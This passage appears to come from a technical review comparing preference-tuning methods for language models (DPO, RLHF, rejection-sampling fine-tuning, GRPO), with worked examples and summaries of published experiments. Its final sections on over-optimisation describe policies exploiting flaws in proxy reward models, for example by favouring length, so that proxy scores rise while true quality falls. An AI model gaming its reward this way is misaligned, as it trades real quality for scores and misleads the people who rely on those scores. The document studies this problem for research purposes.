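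Suppose the preferred answer in a training pair starts with "Yes". DPO raises the probability of "Yes" as the opening word, so the total probability of the other opening words must fall. "Certainly" may become less probable, and an answer that starts with it can then lose implicit reward even though it means the same thing. Words don't compete for probability in an explicit reward model. If the two answers have similar representations, training on one raises the score of both.

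Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token answers when the hidden representations stay fixed. The implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model instead learns a direction in the representations that separates preferred from rejected answers in the training data. It ranks an unseen pair correctly if the better answer scores higher along that direction.

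They then tested four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on statements that the model should agree with. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the reward models to prefer agreement. Both the explicit and implicit reward models ranked these original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models ranked almost every paraphrase the wrong way round. This was a severe test because the models had only eight answers to learn from, and training on varied data should do less damage.

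The differences were less one-sided in experiments with UltraFeedback's chat comparisons and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were consistently more accurate on ordinary held-out answers. They were also more accurate when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish, although both kinds of model did worse on these than on the original answers. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well as the explicit ones or better.

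*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that implicit rewards consistently did worse than explicit ones in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. It left coding and reasoning to future work, so its result doesn't contradict the findings on mathematics and code. For a developer with few labels, the explicit reward model's advantage seems most reliable when the new answers cover similar subjects to the labelled ones but are worded differently.

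Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write good ones. This contradicts another explanation for why implicit reward models do worse, which is that judging is easier than writing and they have to learn both. To give every correct answer an implicit reward 5β higher than every incorrect one, a policy needs to make correct answers at most e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as they were before training. If their total probability started at one in a billion, the policy will still almost never write one.

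An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles confirmed this. These are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and they are easy to check but hard to find. After training on valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter implicit model never generated a valid route, but it picked the valid one in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model.

This is good evidence against one explanation of the accuracy gap, but it doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' wider claim that learning a good policy directly takes more comparisons than learning a reward. The implicit model in this test had learned to judge routes but was useless as a policy, so high accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that DPO has produced a model that answers well.

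### What imitation gets from the same comparisons

The simplest way to use the comparisons in filtered fine-tuning is to train the model on each preferred answer and discard the other. The model then gets no information about which answer was rejected, so for a given prompt, a preference for answer C over A produces the same training example as a preference for C over B.

The loss of information shows up even with unlimited labels. Suppose both answers in every pair come from the reference model. An exact fit to the winners then gives

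new probability of y = 2 × reference probability of y × chance that y wins

where the chance is for y against a random answer from the reference model. In the original three-answer example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. They win 37%, 59% and 78% of their comparisons, so their new probabilities are 0.37, 0.47 and 0.16. The mean reward rises from 0.6 to 0.79, while DPO and RLHF with β = 1 both reach 1.10 under ideal conditions.

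More labels would make the estimate of 0.79 more precise but wouldn't raise it. No answer can win more than 100% of its comparisons, so imitating the winners can at most double any answer's probability. This limit helps explain why fine-tuning on preferred summaries did so little in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, although not all the summaries they compared came from the model they were training. If a stronger model or a skilled person wrote the preferred answers, the model being trained can learn much more by imitating them, because the answers contain information that the labels don't.

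A developer can also train a reward model on the n comparisons and use it to filter new samples. The filter can score answers that no person has seen, and it depends on the accuracy of an explicit reward rather than an implicit one. With a perfect reward model, keeping the best of four samples raises the mean reward in the example from 0.79 to 1.28. This gain requires no more labels once the reward model is accurate, but the developer must sample four answers for every one that the policy imitates.

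## What fresh samples and rejected answers add

Swamy and colleagues' online DPO used the same loss as ordinary DPO but trained on new answers, and its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The choice of loss may therefore matter less than the many papers on new losses suggest. Tajwar and colleagues argue more generally that two ingredients explain most of the differences between methods. These are sampling new answers from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad answers, which they call a negative gradient.

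This view predicts that one round of imitation, which uses neither fresh samples nor rejected answers, will do worst, and that adding either will help. It also predicts that offline imitation will still be good enough when the best answers are already likely under the reference model.

### Covering every good answer or settling on a few

Tajwar and colleagues explain the effects of fresh samples and rejected answers through the two directions of the KL divergence, whose value depends on the order of its two distributions. Imitation minimises KL(target ‖ policy), where the target is the distribution that the training answers come from. This divergence is an average over the target's answers, and it becomes very large if the policy almost never gives an answer that is common under the target. The objective is called "mode-covering" because the policy has to cover all the good answers.

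RLHF works in the other direction. If we substitute the formula for the optimal policy π* into the RLHF objective, we get

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model) = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective means minimising KL(policy ‖ π*). This divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so omitting a good answer adds little to it as long as the answers the policy gives are good. Suppose π* gives two good answers equally often and the policy always gives one of them. KL(policy ‖ π*) is only 0.69 nats, while KL(π* ‖ policy) is infinite. Minimising KL(policy ‖ π*) is called "mode-seeking" because the policy can settle on one peak, or mode, of π*.

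With enough training, a flexible policy reaches the target either way. The direction matters because developers usually stop earlier. Tajwar and colleagues work out a single gradient step for a policy with one adjustable score per answer, where a higher score means a higher probability. Imitating answers from π* changes each score in proportion to

π*(y) − π(y)

and the RLHF objective changes it in proportion to

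π(y) × [log (π*(y) / π(y)) + KL(π ‖ π*)]

In the three-answer example with β = 1, before any training, the bracket equals the answer's reward minus the mean reward of 0.6. The changes are:

| Answer | Starting probability | Optimal probability | Change from imitating π* | Change from the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.21 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.47 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |

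Both objectives push A down by about the same amount. The RLHF objective then favours B, a good answer that the policy already gives often, while imitation favours C. This is compatible with the idea that on-policy sampling helps most when the best answers are rare, because the imitation column assumes a supply of answers from π*, which nobody has. Real training data come from the reference model or some other source, where an answer like C may never appear. An on-policy method samples again after each update, so a rare good answer turns up more often as its probability grows.

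Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the mode-seeking objective moves probability faster under certain conditions. For example, if the policy gives two answers with the same probability p, and their optimal probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, one imitation step separates their scores by 0.4 and one RLHF step separates them by 1.61p. The RLHF step is larger only if p is above about 0.25, so the mode-seeking objective is faster only for answers the policy already gives fairly often.

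### Rare and common best answers

Tajwar and colleagues tested the exception for likely answers on problems where they could control how likely the best answers were under the reference model. The simplest was a bandit, a problem with one decision and an immediate reward. Each prompt was a single token, each answer was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was the average score of the answer's tokens. The highest-scoring tokens were rare under the reference model in one version and common in the other.

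They first varied how often best-of-n drew new samples, keeping the total number of samples fixed. Small, frequent batches worked better than large, stale ones in both versions, but staleness did much less harm when the best answers were common. They then compared offline methods. IPO, which lowers the probability of bad answers, beat both best-of-n imitation and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates every answer but weights higher-reward answers more heavily. Adding a term to best-of-n that also lowered the probability of bad answers brought it close to IPO. This negative gradient helped less when the best answers were common, and in a simpler version with one-token answers, best-of-n beat IPO.

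The next experiments used language models and rewards based on answer length, with a reward model trained on comparisons.

| Which answer wins | Best answers under the reference model | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | DPO against imitating winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter one | Rare | Better results | DPO much better |
| The one closer to average length | Common | Little difference | Similar |
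| The shorter one, in data made up mostly of shortened answers | Rare | Better results, with larger gaps in the reward model's scores | DPO much better |

In the third task, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the answers in the comparisons to a random, usually short length, so the data overlapped little with what the reference model would write. They did not test the remaining combination, where the best answers are common but the comparisons cover them poorly.

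The same pattern appeared with more realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, fresher samples improved both RWR and REINFORCE with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO beat imitation of the preferred answers in that setup and on UltraFeedback with Mistral 7B. A reward model scored the answers instead of human judges, so these tests show which method scores highest under that model.

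The exception for imitation may rarely apply to general assistants. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels usually favour much longer answers than the reference model tends to write, so the answers labelled best are ones that model rarely produces.

### Fresh samples need a reliable judge

On-policy sampling shows where the policy has moved, but the new answers still have to be scored. In RLHF, a reward model trained only on the original comparisons scores them. Tajwar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting comparisons that cover a broader range of answers than the reference model gives. They did not study how the reward model's quality affects the benefit of fresh samples.

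DPO also needs broad coverage, for a different reason. Xu and colleagues' example showed that DPO's loss doesn't stop probability from moving to answers that appear in no comparison, so the fixed pairs have to cover the answers that training might make more probable. An on-policy method doesn't need such pairs if its reward model generalises correctly to those answers. A verifier provides a stronger guarantee, since a unit test's result doesn't depend on whether anyone has seen the program before.

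Sampling after every update is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well with eight steps per sample as with one. Imitating best-of-n samples worked better with two steps than with one, but too much reuse harmed it. They attribute the difference to PPO's limit on the size of each update. Imitation has no such limit, so training repeatedly on old samples pulls the policy back towards the older policy that generated them.

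### Where the freed probability goes

When training lowers the probability of a bad answer, in the simplest case the freed probability goes mostly to answers that are already likely. If training lowers A's score until its probability halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, and leaves the other scores alone, B rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and C from 0.1 to 0.15. B gains four times as much as C because it started out four times as likely. Tajwar and colleagues call DPO mode-seeking in this sense, although DPO does not minimise KL(policy ‖ π*) directly.

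In a language model, the freed probability can also go to answers outside the training data. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm with DPO, both the preferred and rejected answers became less probable. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, the preferred answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. In both experiments, imitating the preferred answers made both kinds more probable. Tajwar and colleagues think DPO's results differed partly because UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are easier to tell apart. The Pythia and Mistral models also differed in size.

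Their theory supports the same conclusion. A negative gradient makes the preferred answer more probable than imitation would if raising one answer's probability does not, on average, raise the other's. But similar answers share many words and features, so their probabilities usually rise and fall together, and lowering the worse answer's probability can also lower the better one's.

However, pairs of similar answers may be the most useful. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), Hamdan and Yuret (2025) found that models learned substantially more from near-miss answers than from random wrong ones. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. A developer choosing rejected answers may therefore have to balance how much a model can learn from them against the risk of lowering the probability of the preferred answers too.

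### Online DPO and other hybrids

Tajwar and colleagues also tested online DPO, which uses both fresh samples and rejected answers. Like Swamy and colleagues, they used a reward model to rank new answers and form the pairs, but they kept sampling from the latest policy throughout training.

In the two length tasks where the best answers were rare, online DPO learned faster and did better than ordinary DPO, PPO or on-policy imitation. When the best answers were common, all the methods performed similarly. Online IPO also beat offline IPO in the bandit problem. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that sampling provides coverage, and that comparing two answers then gives a stronger, less noisy signal than PPO gets from the same samples. They don't claim that online DPO will always beat PPO.

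Another hybrid, RS-DPO, which Khaki and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines rejection sampling with DPO.

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments strongly support using fresh samples and negative gradients when a reward model scores the answers and the best answers are rare. The evidence is more mixed in mathematics, where a verifier checks the answers and filtered fine-tuning can also use fresh samples.

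### Expert iteration and PPO on word problems

Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration could beat PPO without using rejected answers. After supervised fine-tuning, their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 41% of the GSM8K problems. PPO raised this to 44% with a simple reward for correct answers and to 46% using a learned reward model, while expert iteration raised it to 48%. With the 13-billion-parameter model, expert iteration reached 53%, compared with 51% for PPO's best result.

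The paper describes PPO and expert iteration as needing similar numbers of samples, but by its own counts for these runs, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 samples, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so drawing 96 answers to each takes some 720,000 samples in a single round. Expert iteration performed better, and despite the extra samples it took about as long to train as PPO, roughly a day, because PPO's memory requirements slowed its sampling.

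Havrilla and colleagues also started from a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning. PPO then scored 32% on GSM8K and expert iteration 31%. When they cut expert iteration from 96 samples per problem to 4, it needed about as many samples as PPO, but its final accuracy was a few points lower. Expert iteration compared better on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, where it was nearly as sample-efficient as PPO and reached 58%, compared with 44% for PPO.

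In one of their smaller tests, they had PPO discard the lowest-scoring samples for each problem and train on the rest, which made its data more like expert iteration's. Most versions of this lowered accuracy, and the best setting they found kept every sample.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got a much worse result for expert iteration. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. One of the smaller models reached 60% on GSM8K after PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration. Each round drew 64 answers per problem, kept the distinct correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them. Changing the learning rate in the first round made only one or two points' difference.

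Zhao and colleagues observed something like mode-seeking in models that had learned several ways of writing solutions. In one experiment, the training data contained two styles of Python code and one of ordinary English. During the first pass through the problems, PPO made the model write almost entirely in one of the code styles, and most of the accuracy gain came at the same time. Expert iteration shifted the model only slightly towards that style, and the model still used the others.

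Settling on one style was risky because PPO could settle on a poor one. In another experiment, the model gave 62% of its answers in a less accurate style and 28% in a more accurate one before PPO. PPO still settled on the more accurate style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of pretraining data in the less accurate style, the mix of answers before PPO was similar, but PPO settled on the less accurate style and final accuracy was lower.

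They suspect that expert iteration lagged because every round restarted from the original model. That can't be the whole explanation, since Havrilla and colleagues also restarted each round and found that restarting was crucial for the best performance.

### Filtering with constant resampling

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples throughout training. Their version of RAFT used an answer check instead of a reward model. In each iteration, they took 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampled four answers to each and trained only on the correct ones. They tuned every algorithm and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems, averaging the results of 16 attempts at each problem.

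| Method | Trains on wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | not reported |

Like RAFT, RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, but it also adjusts each update for how far the policy has moved since it wrote the answers, and limits each update as PPO does. These changes brought it within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Correcting for stale samples added 3.8 points on Qwen, far more than the remaining gap to GRPO. Without the limit, the adjustment did worse than plain RAFT.

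Using wrong answers could even be harmful. In this study, REINFORCE gave a correct answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. If all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update made all four less likely without making a correct answer more likely in their place. When the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 41% of groups. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so these groups produce no update. Xiong and colleagues traced most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to this difference, and found that dividing by the standard deviation had little effect. A modified REINFORCE that skipped groups with identical rewards scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

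Iterative DPO uses both of Tajwar and colleagues' ingredients, fresh samples and negative gradients, but it finished last among the trained Qwen models in Xiong and colleagues' comparison. Xu and colleagues also found that it did poorly on code. Both results suggest that the two ingredients are not sufficient, although Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO with different software from the other methods.

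Wrong answers did seem to help later in training. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training only on correct answers makes the model's answers too similar for it to keep finding new solutions.

### GRPO against rejection sampling on 100 problems

GRPO may succeed because it filters its own training data. Groups with identical rewards produce no update, so training concentrates on problems of intermediate difficulty. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested whether rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) could catch up with GRPO if it trained on those same problems.

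The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each problem gave a range of whole numbers, filtered and transformed them, and asked for a result such as a count or a median, so a program could check every answer. Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each problem from the untrained model and used the results to build three training sets:

- The easy set had 100 problems that the model had solved at least six times out of eight.
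- The mixed set had 100 problems, split about evenly between easy, medium and hard. The model had solved each hard problem at most once.
- The curated set had the 73 problems in the mixed set that the model had solved at least once but not every time.

On the easy and mixed sets, both methods used 19,200 samples. RFT drew 192 answers per problem from the untrained model and trained for several passes on the distinct correct ones. In each of 300 steps, GRPO drew eight answers to each of eight problems from the latest policy, then updated the policy once. On the curated set, GRPO again used 19,200 samples but RFT had 14,016. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set and used a single published recipe for GRPO, so the tuning favoured RFT.

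GRPO won on all three sets. The untrained model solved 67.3% of 300 test problems, and the averages over three runs were:

| Training set | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Choosing the problems in advance did not help RFT. Before training began, Chaudhry had registered a prediction that this would close most of RFT's gap with GRPO, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set. The difference is too small to show that curation is harmful, but the lack of improvement suggests that GRPO's choice of problems explains little of its advantage here.

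Most of GRPO's improvement came on hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems and the RFT models solved between 23.3% and 29.7%. After GRPO on the mixed set, the model solved 58.0%. On easy problems, every method scored between 92% and 97%.

Fresh samples explained part of the difference. Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on the curated set, sampling from the latest policy in the second and third. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This version also trained for slightly longer and on more answers, so the gain did not come purely from resampling. The other 7.7 points could come from learning from wrong answers, sampling 300 times instead of three, a higher learning rate or the larger number of samples.

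The scoring method is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead over RFT. Any answer that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's longer answers reached that limit more often. Even if every truncated RFT answer had been right and every truncated GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. Rewarding responses at random, or for stating an answer in the right format, lowered test accuracy, so GRPO's gains depended on rewarding correctness.

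Truncation was worse on a separate set of harder problems, where it cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, depending on the run. Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. In a later exploratory test with twice the token limit, GRPO's lead on the curated set was 15.0 points on the ordinary test problems and 11.5 on the harder ones.

This careful test covered only one RFT recipe, one synthetic task and one model, with three runs per method. Chaudhry trained only small matrices added to the model, not all its weights, and chose the easy and mixed comparisons after seeing test results. Running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points, so the 3.2 points from resampling are uncertain.

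RFT also had an obvious weakness, since Chaudhry did not limit how many correct answers each problem could contribute. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only about 7% of the training answers (595 of 7,961). A cap might have helped on these hard problems, where GRPO gained most. RFT barely improved on the untrained model, so GRPO's lead over RFT was about as large as its lead over the untrained model.

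### One attempt and many attempts

Most of these results measure accuracy on a single attempt. Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to see whether training lets it solve new problems or only makes it more reliable. On 100 of Chaudhry's test problems, pass@64 was 98.0% for the untrained model, about 96% after GRPO and 94% to 96% after RFT. GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. However, the untrained model's pass@64 was already so high that it had almost no room to rise.

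Havrilla and colleagues saw pass@96 rise from 72% for the supervised model to 80% after expert iteration and 77% after PPO with the simple reward. But long training on a fixed dataset had made the supervised model's answers somewhat less varied. Half as much supervised fine-tuning gave a pass@96 of 76%, although single-attempt accuracy was lower.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of training on correct and wrong answers. According to Chaudhry's summary, only raising the probability of correct answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k, while only lowering the probability of wrong answers often matched GRPO.

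The three-answer example suggests why. Suppose B and C both count as correct, and training on a sample of B doubles B's weight relative to the other two. B's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.57, but C's falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Lowering A's probability instead raises B and C by the same proportion. With unlimited samples, imitation would also keep B and C in proportion, because C would appear in the data a quarter as often as B, but a small batch may not include C at all.

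### Why the filtering results disagree

The studies differ in how often the filtering method drew new samples and in how many problems it trained on.

| Study | How often filtering resampled | Training problems | Result for filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | Every iteration | About 860,000 | 0.2 points below GRPO with RAFT++, 4.0 below with RAFT |
| Havrilla and colleagues, 7B | Two rounds | About 7,500 | 2 points above the best PPO, with about ten times the samples |
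| Zhao and colleagues, 150M | Three rounds | About 7,500 | More than 15 points below PPO |
| Chaudhry, one round | Once | 73 to 100 | 8.4 to 10.9 points below GRPO |
| Chaudhry, repeated | Three rounds | 73 | 7.7 points below GRPO |

Frequent resampling probably explains much of the contrast between Xiong and colleagues' results and Chaudhry's. RAFT always trained on answers from a recent policy, while single-round RFT trained on answers from a model it was meant to improve on. Chaudhry points to the same difference and says the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But resampling can't explain everything, because Havrilla and colleagues used fewer rounds than Zhao and colleagues and got a much better result.

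The number of problems also matters. Two hundred iterations of RAFT would use about 205,000 problems, less than a quarter of the collection, so no problem need be repeated. Chaudhry trained the RFT models for four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 problems. At the highest learning rate Chaudhry tried, going from four passes to eight cut validation accuracy on the mixed set from 67% to 57%, which looks like overfitting. GRPO training also reused each problem many times, but with new answers each time.

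Differences in problem difficulty probably widen the gap when the filter doesn't cap the number of correct answers kept per problem. A model that at first solves a hard problem only rarely will solve it more often as it improves, but only a method that keeps sampling can use the new correct answers, because a fixed set keeps its original imbalance between easy and hard problems. The imbalance does less harm if most of the problems are easy or if each hard one is sampled many times. Havrilla and colleagues drew 96 samples per problem, which may have helped expert iteration in this way.

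PPO was also easier to match in Havrilla and colleagues' study, where it improved on the supervised model by only 3 to 5 points. They found that neither method explored much beyond solutions the model could already produce, which would leave little to gain from training on wrong answers.

The mathematics results support using fresh samples more strongly than they support using rejected answers. Xiong and colleagues' filtering method nearly matched GRPO without learning from any wrong answers, and their REINFORCE runs show that wrong answers can make training worse. Rejected answers may still help preserve variety in long runs, and Tajwar and colleagues' case for them is stronger when the data are fixed comparisons. No study here varied the frequency of resampling across its full range while keeping everything else the same. Running RFT on Chaudhry's 73 curated problems, with new samples at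 every step and a cap on answers per problem, would show how much of the remaining 7.7 points comes from the rejected answers.

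## Over-optimisation in each method

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the score a method optimises while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. New answers are useful only if they can be judged, and every way of judging them produces some errors. DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, because its implicit reward has flaws of its own. Filtered fine-tuning can teach a policy to repeat whatever errors the filter lets through.

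### How quality rises and falls under a reward model

Measuring true quality with human raters takes many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold scores.

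The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the proxy's top answer among 30,000 samples had a better gold score than the sponge, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

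Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)  
reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. At the peak, the slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b log d for reinforcement learning, which gives:

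| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a / (2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / (4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain has gone | a / b | e^(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For example, with hypothetical values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and requires about 1,400 samples per prompt.

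Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning law can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a lower b for both methods, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

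Answer quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the answers become less familiar. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true score and noise, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then gives half the improvement the proxy predicts, but more selection never makes the answers worse.

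### Why equal KL is not equal optimisation

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n always samples from the initial policy and selects only on score, so its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and some of the movement is unrelated to the reward. Suppose a policy always gives the same good answer, in ten equally likely wordings. If it settles on one wording, it moves 2.3 nats, but neither its proxy score nor its gold score changes. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal with little KL divergence.

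Two methods at a KL divergence of 10 nats may have optimised the reward to very different degrees. Gao and colleagues found that PPO and best-of-n looked more alike when their gold scores were compared at equal proxy scores. PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

The KL penalty also helped less than its place in the RLHF objective suggests, doing about as much good as early stopping in this setup. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, and otherwise just made the policy stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their experiments also leave out the error that arises when human labels don't match what people really want.

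### DPO over-optimises without a reward model

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported a slight decline in dialogue quality late in training and left open whether this was over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested for over-optimisation systematically on the Reddit summarisation task in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a loss that penalises each ranked pair in proportion to how far the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward falls short of 1. They ran each loss with seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

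Win rates for the summaries again rose and then fell as β decreased and the policy moved further from the reference model. Many runs with a low β peaked after a quarter of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. At that point the model had seen no comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

The reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the data don't favour either law. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points near 50%, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints mean little. The hump did recur, however, across losses and model sizes, and in a smaller dialogue test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

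IPO was the loss least affected by over-optimisation. It usually moved the policy less for the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none with it. This supports the argument that IPO's fixed target controls drift better than DPO's unlimited one.

Model size mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. The difference from their results may arise because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so enlarging it improves both. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model reduced over-optimisation.

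### Length and the lack of warning signs

Preference data often favour longer answers, and DPO can turn this mild tendency into a strong one. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward an answer's length alone could predict. Length predicted much more of it in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to the reference model. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad.

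Adding a term to DPO that discouraged long answers raised the 2.8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rates, but the policy still over-optimised, possibly more than before. DPO must therefore also be exploiting other features, which are harder to identify than length.

A developer watching the training statistics would also get little warning. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best.

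### Why DPO's loss ignores unseen answers

In RLHF, the policy writes unfamiliar answers and the reward model may overrate them. DPO never scores new answers during training, but, as Xu and colleagues' example showed, its loss doesn't stop probability from moving to answers that appear in no comparison. In another three-answer example, from Rafailov and colleagues, two judges compare A with B and disagree, while nobody compares C with anything. DPO's loss is then

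−log σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) − log σ(r̂(B) − r̂(A))

The loss reaches its minimum, 1.39, whenever A and B have equal implicit rewards. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the untrained policy meets this condition, and so does a policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91. A and B are both ten times less probable than before, so their log ratios have fallen by the same amount and the difference is still zero. As long as A and B shrink by the same factor, C's probability can get arbitrarily close to 1 without changing the loss.

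The judges' disagreement simplifies the example but isn't essential. The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses depend only on the difference between two log ratios, so dividing both answers' probabilities by the same number doesn't change them.

The RLHF objective penalises the second policy, which is 1.80 nats from the reference model. With β = 1, RLHF would produce it only if a poor reward model scored C about 4.5 points above A and B, whereas DPO's loss allows it without any mistake about C.

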